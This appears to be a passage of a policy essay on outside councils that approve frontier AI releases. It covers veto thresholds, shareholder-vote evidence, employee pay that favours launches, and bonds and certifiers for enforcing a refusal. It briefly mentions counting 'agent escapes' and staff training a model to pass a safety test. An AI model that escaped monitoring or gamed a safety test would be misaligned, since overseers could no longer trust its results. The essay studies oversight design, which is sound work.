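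Some requests cannot wait 20 days. If attackers are exploiting a flaw that only the new model can find, two members chosen beforehand by the council could let named security teams use the model for seven days. The record would show who asked, what evidence they gave and who agreed, and the full council would review the decision within the seven days. Developers will be tempted to call every launch urgent, so the council should publish how often anyone uses this route. If nobody answers an emergency request, the developer can still withdraw or repair its existing models, but it may not release the new one.

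### One objection or three

Before a rocket launch, mission control asks each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" puts the launch on hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this as an example of a workable veto. Whether a council should give each member the same veto depends on how often members are wrong.

Suppose the five members judge independently, and each objects to 80% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how well people judge frontier releases. If each member objects with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *j* members object is C(5, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *j*), where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of five.

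If one objection blocks, a release goes ahead only when all five consent. The council therefore stops 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% of unsafe releases and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41.0% of safe ones. If blocking takes three objections, the chances of three, four and five objections add up:

- Unsafe: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94.2%
- Safe: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.9%

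| Objections needed to block | Unsafe releases stopped | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% |

If five of the next 100 releases were unsafe, a council that blocked on one objection would stop practically all five, along with 39 of the 95 safe ones. If it required three objections, it would stop fewer than one safe release but let through about one unsafe release in 17. One objection may be the right rule for publishing weights, which nobody can take back. Two or three would suit a limited release that the developer can withdraw. Blocking on one objection also makes hold-up easier, because a developer would have to satisfy five people who could each demand something in return for not objecting.

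The wording of the threshold matters when a member is absent. With all five voting, "three objections block" and "three consents approve" give the same result. If one member is ill and has no alternate, a council that needs three objections to block a release stops only 81.9% of unsafe releases. A council that needs three consents to approve a release stops 97.3%, but it also blocks 5.2% of safe releases. This is again the difference between a veto and an approval right, and it is a good reason to write the rule in terms of consents.

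### Why five approvers are worth less than five

Real council members do not judge independently, because they read the same package. Suppose the package lacks the decisive evidence for one unsafe release in ten, so members see what looks like a safe model and object only 10% of the time. Each member's overall objection rate stays at 80% if they object to about 88% of the other unsafe releases. A council that blocks on one objection then stops 94.1% of unsafe releases, compared with 99.97% if members judged independently. It misses about one unsafe release in 17 instead of one in 3,125. If blocking requires three objections, the share stopped is 88.7%, compared with 94.2% for independent members. Adding members would help very little under a majority rule, since they would read the same incomplete package.

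Members can also share a blind spot even when the evidence is complete. They may all come from cybersecurity and misread a biological risk, or defer to a respected chair. They may also rely on the same AI tools, as the outside researchers did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. If all five used one AI system to summarise the package, they could all miss the same paragraph. If members always agreed, the council would be no better than one person, stopping 80% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones whatever the threshold.

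Shared evidence can also cause false alarms. A badly designed test might lead all five members to object to a safe release, so a council that needs three objections to block a release would block more than 0.9% of safe ones.

A council can recover some independence through its procedure. Members should record a provisional vote and their reasons before they discuss the case, so that the first speaker does not sway everybody. The council should also use more than one evaluator and let each choose some of its own tests. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. But these evaluators all depend on access to the same company, so adding a second one cannot fully replace a right to search the company's records.

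### Why shareholders rarely refuse

Shareholders can reject many management proposals but seldom do. *Management (of) Proposals* (Babenko, Choi and Sen, 2022) covers 26,981 proposals that managers of American companies put to a vote between 2003 and 2015, excluding director elections and, from 2010, advisory votes on pay. Shareholders approved 97.0% of the proposals overall and 82.2% of those that needed a supermajority.

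Some of these victories came from managers' influence over the vote. About 3.5 times as many proposals narrowly passed as narrowly failed. Without interference the two groups should be about the same size, because managers can't predict a result that precisely when they set the agenda. Babenko and colleagues estimate that managers changed the outcome of about 65% of the proposals heading for a narrow defeat. Unlike other shareholders, managers can usually see votes as they arrive, so they know when to lobby, withdraw a proposal or ask for support from investors who do business with the company.

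Managers may also postpone a vote. In May 2009 the consumer goods company Jarden delayed a vote on a share plan by a week, and the plan then passed by less than 0.3 percentage points. Share prices rose by an unexpected 5.3% on average after a narrow defeat, which suggests that investors thought many of these proposals were bad for the company. A council can prevent much of this by keeping votes sealed and recording every contact with management while an application is open.

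Another, more encouraging explanation for the lack of refusals is that managers who expect a bad proposal to fail may improve it or never make it. Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, tested this in Britain, where shareholders then had a binding vote if an acquisition exceeded 25% of the buyer's size on any of several measures. They examined 1,264 deals from 1992 to 2010, of which 383 needed a vote. Shareholders approved every deal that reached a meeting.

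Yet buyers' shareholders gained $13.6 billion in total when companies announced deals that needed a vote, and lost $3 billion on the rest. Larger deals may differ in other ways, so Becht and colleagues compared deals just above and just below the threshold, and found that those needing a vote still did better. They argue that the prospect of a vote kept chief executives from overpaying. In a later article with the same title, Polo, Becht and Rossi (2019) add that boards and their bankers usually know well in advance whether shareholders will reject a deal, and that managers would take a defeat as a vote of no confidence.

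The same bargaining could happen before a council votes. A developer that expects an objection might add a safeguard or wait another month, and the public would see only a unanimous approval. The delays Zico Kolter described at OpenAI may be an example. A council that never refuses could therefore be either very effective or useless. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, so the council should publish what the developer first asked for in each application and what the council finally approved.

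The comparison with acquisitions is limited because British shareholders were protecting their own money and could judge a deal by its price, whereas a safety council protects other people from harm that is much harder to estimate. Managers can also avoid a vote. When the American food company Kraft bid for Cadbury in 2010, Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, thought the price was too high. Kraft would have needed a vote to issue new shares worth 20% or more of its existing stock, so it changed the financing to stay below that threshold.

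Britain has since dropped the requirement that Becht and colleagues studied. Since 29 July 2024, listed companies must disclose large acquisitions but need shareholders' approval only for reverse takeovers, according to CMS's *FCA overhauls the UK listing regime*. ICAEW's *FCA reforms UK listing rules* (2024) explains that the regulator wanted to attract companies that were choosing to list elsewhere. AI developers could put similar pressure on a government that required outside approval if they could move their releases to a country without that requirement.

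## Putting staff pay and other incentives to outside approval

A safety council votes on evidence from the developer's own staff, who choose which tests to run, how long to look for problems and how to describe an unclear result. Most of these staff may also own shares that rise in value when a new model comes out. If everyone who prepares an application gains from a launch, their choices can bias the decision before the council meets, without anybody lying. An approver can try to prevent this by reviewing staff incentives as well as the model.

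### How pay can favour a launch

Milestone bonuses have the most direct effect because they pay a team for shipping a product by a certain date or reaching a revenue target. A two-week delay can cost the team the whole bonus even if it costs the company very little. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, warns that without board support, a safety team ends up arguing with people "whose targets depend on the launch".

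Equity affects far more people. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion of it when the company listed (Compton, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, 2026). Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* puts the average at nearly $44 million, excluding the founders, though early employees probably hold much more than recent ones. Support staff also receive equity, which a 2024 advertisement for an administrative job at Anthropic described as "a major component of the total compensation" (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires*, 2026).

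Vesting terms can tie pay to a particular event. Anthropic gave its top executives stock units that vested over time, but only if the registration statement for its stock-market listing took effect, according to Financial Express. Until November, a safety problem serious enough to delay the listing would also have delayed this part of their pay.

Staff gain most from a higher share price when they are about to sell. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company's 2026 results. Releasing a popular model just before those results could raise the price they get. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 1.7 billion shares held by staff and other existing shareholders could become eligible for sale on the second full trading day after the results.

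Most employees must then sell through a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. This makes it harder to push for a launch and sell in the same week. But an employee who has arranged to sell in March still loses money if a launch planned for February slips to April. The plans may also help safety because managers can share sensitive information more freely with people who can't immediately trade on it.

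Employees who give their shares away can still have an interest in the share price. Anthropic lets staff who joined before 17 May 2024 pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and adds three dollars for every dollar pledged. If Anthropic makes its contribution in shares, a $1 million pledge gives the charity $4 million in shares, and a 5% rise in the share price adds $200,000.

### The OpenAI revolt and a pending share sale

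When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital. His dismissal put the sale, which valued the company at about $86 billion, in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The share sale went ahead after he returned.

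Employees had other reasons to sign. The board had explained the dismissal only vaguely, and many employees trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse. The letter accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Employees could also see which colleagues had signed, which put pressure on those who hadn't.

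Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later described similarly mixed motives. She said some employees were about to make a lot of money from the sale, others loved their team or cared about the work, and some feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. No public evidence shows how much each motive mattered. Comparing signatures with shareholdings would not show this either, because long-serving employees probably had both more shares and closer ties to Altman.

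The timing still gave employees a financial reason to oppose the board overseeing the company. The board was choosing a chief executive, not deciding on a release, but a safety council could face the same reaction if it refused a model just before a share sale. An approver could reduce this risk by reviewing the terms of the sale beforehand. For example, the buyers could agree not to withdraw or lower their price because the approver had refused a model. They would want a discount for accepting the risk of a refusal, so employees would receive a little less money but have a more certain sale.

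### Exit terms that threatened vested equity

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, which most people would assume they had already earned. Company documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from future share sales, and shares in a private company may be worth little to someone who cannot sell them.

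Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

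OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's shares, but the agreement could still have kept people quiet for years, because an employee deciding whether to speak could not have known that OpenAI wouldn't carry out the threat. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing $4 million faces an expected loss of $400,000, and usually earns nothing by speaking out.

An approver would have found this problem only by reading the exit documents. A summary of OpenAI's equity plan might have said, accurately, that shares vested over four years. The approver should ask for every document that lets the company cancel shares, buy them back or prevent their sale, including those that employees see only when they leave.

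### Why a $50,000 safety bonus is too small

Suppose an employee owns $4 million of shares and a launch would raise their price by 5%, a gain of $200,000. Suppose the developer also offers a $50,000 bonus to anyone who finds a problem serious enough to stop a launch. An employee who found one would still be $150,000 worse off than if the launch had gone ahead, so the bonus would have to be at least $200,000 to remove the incentive to launch.

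The same 5% rise would add about $2.2 million to the average holding at Anthropic. Across all employees it would add $11.6 billion, more than any company would pay in safety bonuses for one launch. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024. If he still held all of them, a 5% rise from the $83 listing price would add about $58 million to their value, compared with his salary of $1.25 million. Sharma wants the chief financial officer to work out, before the board approves a launch, how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and compensation. This would be useful, but somebody without such a large stake should check the assumptions.

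The 5% is invented, and it may be too high for a large company, since investors often expect a new model and the share price already reflects it. A delay also costs the employee less than a cancellation. If they sell 45% of their shares before a postponed launch, they miss a 5% gain on $1.8 million, which is $90,000. If they sell nothing until after the launch, they lose very little.

Shares can also make employees more careful, because a disaster would reduce their value. Suppose that the launch has a probability *p* of causing an accident that halves the share price, and otherwise raises it by 5%. The employee's expected gain is:

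(1 − *p*) × $200,000 − *p* × $2,000,000

This is positive when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. An employee who cared only about money would therefore support a launch with a 5% chance of such an accident, although the people it might injure would probably object. An employee who could sell right after the launch, before any accident, would gain $200,000 whatever the risk.

Most researchers care about more than money, and many could earn a good living elsewhere. Vested wealth may make it easier to object, because a person with $40 million can afford to lose a job. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic's staff had about $119 billion of paper gains on their options at the end of September, of which about $73 billion was vested and exercisable. The company has more influence over staff through their unvested options than through their vested ones.

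### What existing pay rules bind

| Rule | What it covers | What happens after a "no" or a breach |
|---|---|---|
| US advisory vote, at least every three years | Pay of a listed company's top executives, usually five people | Nothing has to change |
| NYSE and Nasdaq rules on equity plans | New share plans and major changes to them, for executives and staff | The company may not adopt the plan |
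| UK binding vote, at least every three years | The policy for directors' pay | The last approved policy stays in force; the company can recover payments outside it |
| Swiss binding vote, normally every year | Total pay for the board and for top management | The company may not pay that total |
| EU limit on bankers' bonuses | Staff whose work could seriously endanger a bank | A bonus may not exceed fixed pay, or twice fixed pay if shareholders agree |
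| US clawback rules since 2023 | Executives' pay based on financial results or share price | The company must recover any excess after correcting its accounts |

The exchange rules on equity plans are the closest model for an AI developer, since they cover ordinary staff and prevent a rejected plan from taking effect. But they let a company make special awards to attract new employees without a vote, and a company generally doesn't need a new vote on a plan it adopted before listing. A plan can also add shares automatically for up to ten years after a single approval. Before it listed, Anthropic prepared a plan that can add shares equal to up to 5% of its outstanding stock each year from 2027 to 2036. Public investors may therefore have to wait a decade for a vote, unless Anthropic makes a major change to the plan.

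Even then, the founders could decide the result with their special share. Anthropic also describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts companies from needing a compensation committee made up only of independent directors. A shareholder vote on pay at Anthropic would therefore not be outside approval. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could provide outside approval, but it would need a new right to do so.

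European banking rules have two other features worth copying. Banks must pay risk-control staff according to how well they do that job, regardless of the profits of the business they check. An AI developer could do the same for the people who test its models. Banks must also hold back at least 40% of a large bonus for several years and be able to reduce it if problems emerge. The limit on bonuses has worked less well, because many banks responded by raising fixed salaries. Britain abolished its version in 2023.

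### Did pay votes change pay?

Britain gave shareholders an advisory vote on executive pay in 2002, more than a decade before it introduced a binding one. *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (Ferri and Maber, 2013) compared pay before and after the advisory vote was introduced and found no clear change in how much chief executives earned or how quickly their pay grew. But companies that faced strong opposition often removed the terms shareholders disliked, such as generous payments to executives who had failed, and pay became more sensitive to poor performance.

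*Say Pays!* (Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, 2016) studied American companies where shareholders proposed adopting a vote on pay before such votes became compulsory. It compared companies where the proposal barely passed with those where it barely failed. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so later differences between them probably come from adopting the vote. Adoption raised a company's market value by about 5% and improved its later profitability, but had little effect on the amount or structure of pay.

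Laws that require pay votes look somewhat more effective in *Say on Pay Laws, Executive Compensation, Pay Slice, and Firm Valuation Around the World* (Correa and Lel, 2016), which covers companies in 38 countries from 2001 to 2012. After countries passed these laws, chief executives' pay grew more slowly and followed performance more closely. The comparison is less precise than one based on close votes, because those countries may have been changing in other ways.

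The results most relevant to a safety council are less encouraging. In *The Efficacy of Shareholder Voting*, Armstrong, Gow and Larcker (2013) studied binding shareholder votes on equity plans. They found little evidence that low support, or even rejection, changed a chief executive's later pay. Companies whose plans shareholders had rejected were more likely to propose another the following year, and shareholders were more likely to approve it.

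None of these studies measured safety. The shareholders also wanted a higher share price, whereas a safety council may need to weaken the link between pay and the share price. The British results are the most useful to a council because companies did remove specific terms that voters had singled out. A council should therefore name the clause it objects to and refuse any new plan that contains it, since a general complaint that pay encourages haste would be easy to ignore.

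A council should also vote on pay plans before employees do the work. Wagner and Wenk argue in *Agency versus Hold-up*, a study of the Swiss reform, that a binding vote on pay amounts can discourage executives from working hard if shareholders can refuse to reward them afterwards. Researchers could likewise put less effort into a model if the council could cancel their bonuses after a year's work. If the council misses its deadline, the last approved plan should continue so that nobody goes unpaid.

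### Four remedies compared

The table applies each remedy to the employee with $4 million of shares.

| Remedy | What changes for the employee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | They must keep the shares for, say, two years after the launch | They still gain if no harm appears in that time |
| No launch-linked awards | They get no bonus for shipping on time | They keep the $200,000 gain on their shares |
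| Clawback | They lose pay if they hid a test result or helped management ignore a refusal | Somebody has to prove it, and the money may be gone |
| Equal pay for staff who object | They keep their bonus, vesting and right to sell shares after objecting | They still earn more if the launch goes ahead |

A ban on launch-linked awards is the easiest measure to adopt, because it places little burden on the company and an outsider can check it by reading the plan. It should cover bonuses, promotions and vesting terms that depend on a release date or on revenue targets that a team can meet only by launching a new model. Otherwise, management could replace a "launch bonus" with a bonus for reaching 10 million users by June.

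Equal pay for objectors is just as important, since an employee may know about a danger that nobody else has noticed. Once a year, somebody outside management could compare the raises, bonuses and dismissals of staff who had objected with those of similar colleagues. Anthropic's executives already get another 12 months of vesting on their time-based equity if the company dismisses them without cause or they resign for good reason. Extending this protection to safety staff, and counting an order to ignore the approver as a good reason to resign, would make refusing such an order much less costly.

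Deferring pay works best for the few people who decide on a release, because they can do the most harm by hurrying, and the delay has to be long enough for problems to appear. Anthropic's founders planned to sell about 3.4 million shares each in the listing, according to Mint, worth roughly $280 million at $83 a share. They can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before they lose their votes on how to use the special share. Selling gives a founder less reason to rush a launch, but it also leaves the founder with less to lose in a disaster and the same voting power.

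Ordinary clawback rules would rarely help. Anthropic's policy allows it to recover pay after a financial restatement, according to Financial Express, but a developer may launch a dangerous model without misstating its accounts. The American rules also exclude shares that vest only with time, which make up much of the pay at technology companies. A developer would need a separate clawback for concealing evidence or going ahead without consent. It should not apply to honest mistakes, because employees would then have a reason to hide those too.

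It is legally safer for a developer to hold back an award until a review is complete than to recover it later. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid, but in 2009 the state's supreme court let Citigroup keep shares that had not vested when an employee resigned. Staff should know the conditions of an award from the start and be able to appeal to somebody outside management.

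### Reviewing plans instead of salaries

The approver should review the rules that determine pay and leave individual salaries to management. A part-time council could not properly assess 5,300 people, and employees might lobby it for raises if it tried. Control over individual salaries would also let the council reward friends inside the company, and could make a court more likely to treat the council as controlling the developer. The right to approve pay rules has a precedent, since Goosehead's owners kept a right to approve incentive plans after their settlement.

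Privacy is another reason for this approach. The council needs to know how pay affects decisions, but it seldom needs employees' names. Management could report the number of employees in each range of shareholdings, what each team would gain from a 5% rise in the share price, and how many people can sell shares within three months of a planned release. It would need to combine very small groups, because a table showing one person in the security team with more than $50 million could identify that person. Anthropic's prospectus does not show how shares are distributed among staff, and outside estimates of the number of employees with at least $100 million range from about 400 to 598.

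The few people who decide on a release should be an exception. The council should see the full terms for the chief executive, the head of safety and anyone else who can approve a launch. It should also approve one-off awards to them. Otherwise management could get around the plan by promising a private bonus.

A developer that defers pay may lose staff to one that doesn't. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A new employer can also replace the deferred shares that a recruit gives up, which defeats the purpose of deferring them.

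Developers cannot safely solve this by agreeing with each other to limit pay, because competition law treats such agreements as wage-fixing. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other companies end agreements not to recruit each other's staff. A law could apply the same pay rules to every developer, as Europe does with its banks. Until such a law exists, a council should limit deferred pay to a small group of staff and concentrate on changes that employees will welcome, such as protection for those who object.

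**Gamed safety metrics.** A bonus for having few incidents gives staff a reason not to report them. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killed 11 workers. Transocean still told shareholders it had achieved its "best year in safety performance" and paid executives partly on that basis, because its measures counted how often incidents happened and how severe they might have been. After public criticism, senior executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

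An AI developer could make the same mistake by rewarding staff for a low number of agent escapes or a high score on a safety test. Staff could then monitor less closely, or train the model for that test. A better bonus would reward people for finding faults early and repairing them, with an outside evaluator judging the quality of the work. A team might still report hundreds of trivial faults, so the council could ask the evaluator to check a random sample and change the measures each year.

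### What developers disclose about safety-linked pay

Anthropic's listing has made some of its incentives public. Cooley's *Executive Compensation* explains that a company filing to go public must describe how it pays its top executives, including salaries, share awards and severance. Larger companies must also explain the reasons for their pay decisions. These rules don't cover Anthropic's thousands of other employees, including most of the people who test models.

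Financial Express describes the executives' salaries, options and stock units, and a ban on hedging (using financial contracts to protect against a fall in the share price). It mentions no bonus or award that depends on safety, but it is a summary, so Anthropic may still have one. The awards it describes vest mainly over time, which is better than paying for launches, though their value still depends on the share price.

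The people who oversee Anthropic have different incentives. Financial Express reports that Neil "Buddy" Shah receives a fixed annual fee for chairing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he does not earn more if the share price rises. Outside directors are to receive $100,000 a year in cash, plus $325,000 in stock awards from 2027. Vas Narasimhan chairs the compensation committee and sits on the board's safety and risk committee, so he is well placed to ask whether a pay plan encourages haste. But about three-quarters of a director's basic pay will be in stock, which gains value if the share price rises. Anthropic could pay members of the safety committee the same total in cash.

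Microsoft, which develops its own AI models and invests in OpenAI, has gone further on security. After serious breaches of its systems, it said that from July 2024 a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would be based on cybersecurity. The measure affects only part of these leaders' pay and does not cover the dangers of Microsoft's AI models. But it shows that a large technology company can tie executives' bonuses to something other than sales and publish the proportion.

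Private companies can disclose much less. The public learned of OpenAI's exit terms from former employees and a journalist. A developer that wants credit for safety-linked pay should publish what it measures, what share of pay depends on the result, who judges the result, and how often someone has lost money for falling short. It should also publish its standard exit agreement, because employees need to read it before deciding whether to speak to an approver.

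## Enforcing a refusal when no court or tribunal will decide

Better pay rules can make staff less willing to help management ignore a refusal, but they cannot force management to obey it. A court can, if the approver has standing and gets an injunction in time. Some approvers, though, will have only a published promise, and others will have a sound contract but no hearing until months after the release. These approvers need a self-enforcing arrangement, which the developer keeps because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

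### Replacing the judge's three jobs

Suppose a safety council refuses consent to release a model, and a month later 40 companies are using that model in what the developer calls a joint evaluation. An adjudicator (a court, arbitrator or tribunal) would establish which model the companies are using, decide whether a joint evaluation counts as a release and, if it does, order the developer to withdraw the model. Without an adjudicator, the parties need another way to do each of these.

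The parties can replace the fact-finding with a measurable trigger, an event they agree on beforehand that anyone with the right records can check. For example, the trigger could be a customer receiving an answer from a model whose fingerprint is not on the council's approved list. Someone could check this in a cloud provider's logs without having to judge whether the release was reckless.

Such triggers can miss the events they are meant to catch. In 2017 the World Bank issued bonds that would give investors' money to affected countries if an epidemic reached set thresholds. Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing for that outbreak because their terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it." Somebody still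 has to define the trigger, measure it and check the measurement.

The parties can name a certifier in advance to interpret the rule in cases that the trigger does not clearly cover. For example, a technical firm might have 48 hours to decide whether 40 companies had access that required consent. A similar method is used for credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. A committee of banks and investment firms votes on whether a default has happened, and sends the question to outside reviewers if too few members agree. The committee is quick, but its members may trade the same contracts. A developer's certifier should have no financial stake in the decision, and the parties should name a substitute in case the first has a conflict of interest.

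OpenAI already has a procedure for resolving disputes with its outside assessors, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists among the protocols. But OpenAI has far less at stake in a dispute over an assessment than in one over a launch, so a procedure that works for assessments may fail for launches.

An automatic consequence can replace the judge's order. Once the certifier confirms a breach, a bank pays out a deposit, an insurance policy lapses or a digital key stops working. Companies already use a bank guarantee of this kind, called a standby letter of credit. The bank pays when it receives the documents listed in the letter, without investigating whether the complaint behind them is fair. The company that bought the guarantee can still dispute the complaint, but only after the bank has paid.

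### When breaking a promise does not pay

Game theorists study promises without judges through repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other many times. If two parties will deal only once, and one can gain by cheating, it has no reason to hold back. If they expect to deal again, a cheat also loses whatever later cooperation would have brought. A developer that cares only about money will obey a refusal when:

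*G* ≤ *pB* + *L*

*G* is what the developer gains by ignoring the refusal, *B* is the penalty, *p* is the chance that the developer has to pay it, and *L* is the present value of the future cooperation the developer would lose.

Cooperation can be worth a lot if it lasts. Suppose an approver's continued support brings a developer $200 million a year, through cheaper insurance and customers who insist on outside approval. At a 10% annual discount rate, that support is worth $2 billion if the developer expects it to continue forever, and about $760 million if the developer expects it to last five years. But if management believes that the next model will put the company beyond competition, or that the company will be bankrupt within months, future cooperation is worth almost nothing and gives the developer little reason to honor a refusal.

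A penalty paid in advance can help enforce a refusal when no court will. In a 1983 article, the economist Oliver Williamson compared this to the old practice of handing over hostages to secure a peace. Requiring a hostage helps screen out parties that plan to cheat, because they will be reluctant to hand over anything valuable. After the deal, the hostage deters cheating because the cheater would lose it. Williamson added that the safest hostage is precious to the giver but worth little to the holder, since a holder who wants to keep it may invent a breach.

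A developer could deposit a bond as the hostage and lose it if it ignores a refusal. On Williamson's reasoning, the forfeited money must not go to the approver, its staff or the certifier. It could go to the national treasury or to a fund for repairing widely used software.

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by ignoring a refusal, about ten and a half days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, and would risk losing only its bond. To deter the developer, the bond has to be at least $2 billion divided by the chance of forfeiture.

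| Chance that the developer loses the bond | Smallest bond that removes the gain |
|---|---|
| 95% | About $2.1 billion |
| 80% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion |

At these amounts the developer would break even if it cheated, so the parties should choose a slightly larger bond. A clear trigger is worth the effort because raising the chance of forfeiture from 50% to 95% cuts the required bond almost in half. If cheating would also certainly cost the developer the $760 million of future cooperation, the bond required at a 50% chance of forfeiture falls from $4 billion to about $2.5 billion.

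Anthropic could afford a $4 billion bond, which is about 3% of its reported cash and short-term investments, and the deposit could earn interest in government debt. But if management thought that ignoring the refusal was worth $200 billion, because the model would give the company a permanent lead, the bond would have to be about $211 billion to deter it, even with a 95% chance of forfeiture. That is more than those holdings. Bonds can discourage an ordinary commercial launch, but they are a poor defence against a company that thinks it is about to gain a permanent lead.

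The parties must also set the bond before anyone knows what the model will earn, and management, which can best estimate those earnings, has a reason to choose a low figure. The parties could set the bond at perhaps 15 days of recent revenue and update it every quarter.

### Who releases a disputed bond?

An escrow agent, usually a bank, would hold the money. Suppose the council reports a breach and tells the agent to pay, while the developer says that the 40 companies were only testing and tells the agent not to. Under many escrow agreements, the agent pays only if both sides agree or a court issues a final order. The agent can also hand the money to a court and ask a judge to decide who gets it, but the parties would then be relying on an adjudicator, which they were trying to avoid.

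A better agreement tells the agent to pay within five days of receiving the certifier's signed statement, even if the developer objects. The developer could still sue. It might claim that the certifier took a bribe, that the statement was about the wrong model or that the bond is an unlawful penalty. If the developer has gone bankrupt, its creditors may want the money too. A private contract cannot remove a court's power over fraud, bankruptcy or the ownership of property, and a bank will follow a court order if it conflicts with the certifier's statement.

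Software can move the money without a bank, but the outcome still depends on people. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund run by code on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million. The code had worked as written, but most of Ethereum's users then agreed to alter the blockchain's record so that investors could get their money back. A bond held in code would also depend on someone to report a breach, which is the certifier's job.

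The bond still improves the approver's position, because the council does not have to sue and prove its loss. The developer loses the money unless it persuades a court to stop the payment, so delay no longer works in its favour. But the model may remain on sale throughout, and the bond will not bring back published weights.

### Publicity, staff, suppliers and insurers

Other people can make a breach expensive or get in its way. They vary a good deal in what they can stop.

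| Lever | What it can stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the refusal | Nothing directly; customers and recruits may leave | Nobody learns of the breach, or few people care |
| Staff refusal | A launch that needs those employees | Management replaces them, or staff side with management |
| Withdrawal by a cloud supplier | Use of the model on that supplier's computers | The supplier profits from the model, or the developer moves it |
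| Withdrawal by an insurer | Sales to customers who require cover | The developer pays its own claims |
| Shared control of weights | Use of any copy that needs the missing key | Somebody has an unlocked copy, or loses a key |
| Locks on chips | Unapproved work on the locked chips | The developer uses other chips or defeats the lock |

Evaluators' publication rights matter because customers and suppliers can't react to a breach they don't know about. Publicity has worked quickly when staff and recruits cared. For example, OpenAI changed its exit terms within days of the reports in Vox. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from research on regulation that a mild step such as a warning works only if the company believes a stronger one will follow. An approver that publishes its refusal should therefore say what will happen next and when. It should leave out details that would help an attacker.

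Staff can physically stop a launch, because somebody has to approve the final version and switch on access. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the andon cord at Toyota, which lets any worker stop the production line without punishment. For irreversible decisions, they would require two people to act together. A developer could choose the two from teams with different managers.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies continued the work, so the protest had less effect on the Pentagon than on Google. Staff may also use their power against the approver, as OpenAI's employees did when its board dismissed Sam Altman.

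Staff who refuse may have little legal protection. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who advised a group of OpenAI whistle-blowers, said that whistle-blower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity (Roose 2024, New York Times). Ignoring a private council may be legal, so these protections may not apply. Refusals may also become less effective as AI does more of the work. Claude models already write most contributions to Anthropic's code, and a company that needs only a dozen people to launch a model can more easily persuade or replace those who refuse.

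A cloud supplier can act much faster than customers or recruits. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting it. Parler went offline and returned about five weeks later with another host. A large AI model is harder to move than a social network because it needs thousands of scarce chips. But OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, so a refusal by Microsoft alone would not keep OpenAI's models off the market.

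Suppliers also have little incentive to act. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, and Amazon would put that income at risk by enforcing a council's refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues want cloud providers, insurers, investors and customers to make outside supervision a condition of their contracts. Such a condition would at least give suppliers a clear right to act. It should let them suspend only the unapproved model, because cutting off the whole company would also hurt hospitals and security teams that use its older models.

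An insurer can refuse to cover harm from a model released without the outside approver's consent. The refusal matters if customers or lenders require the developer to be insured. But a developer with more than $100 billion in cash can pay most claims itself, and no insurer would cover the worst ones in full.

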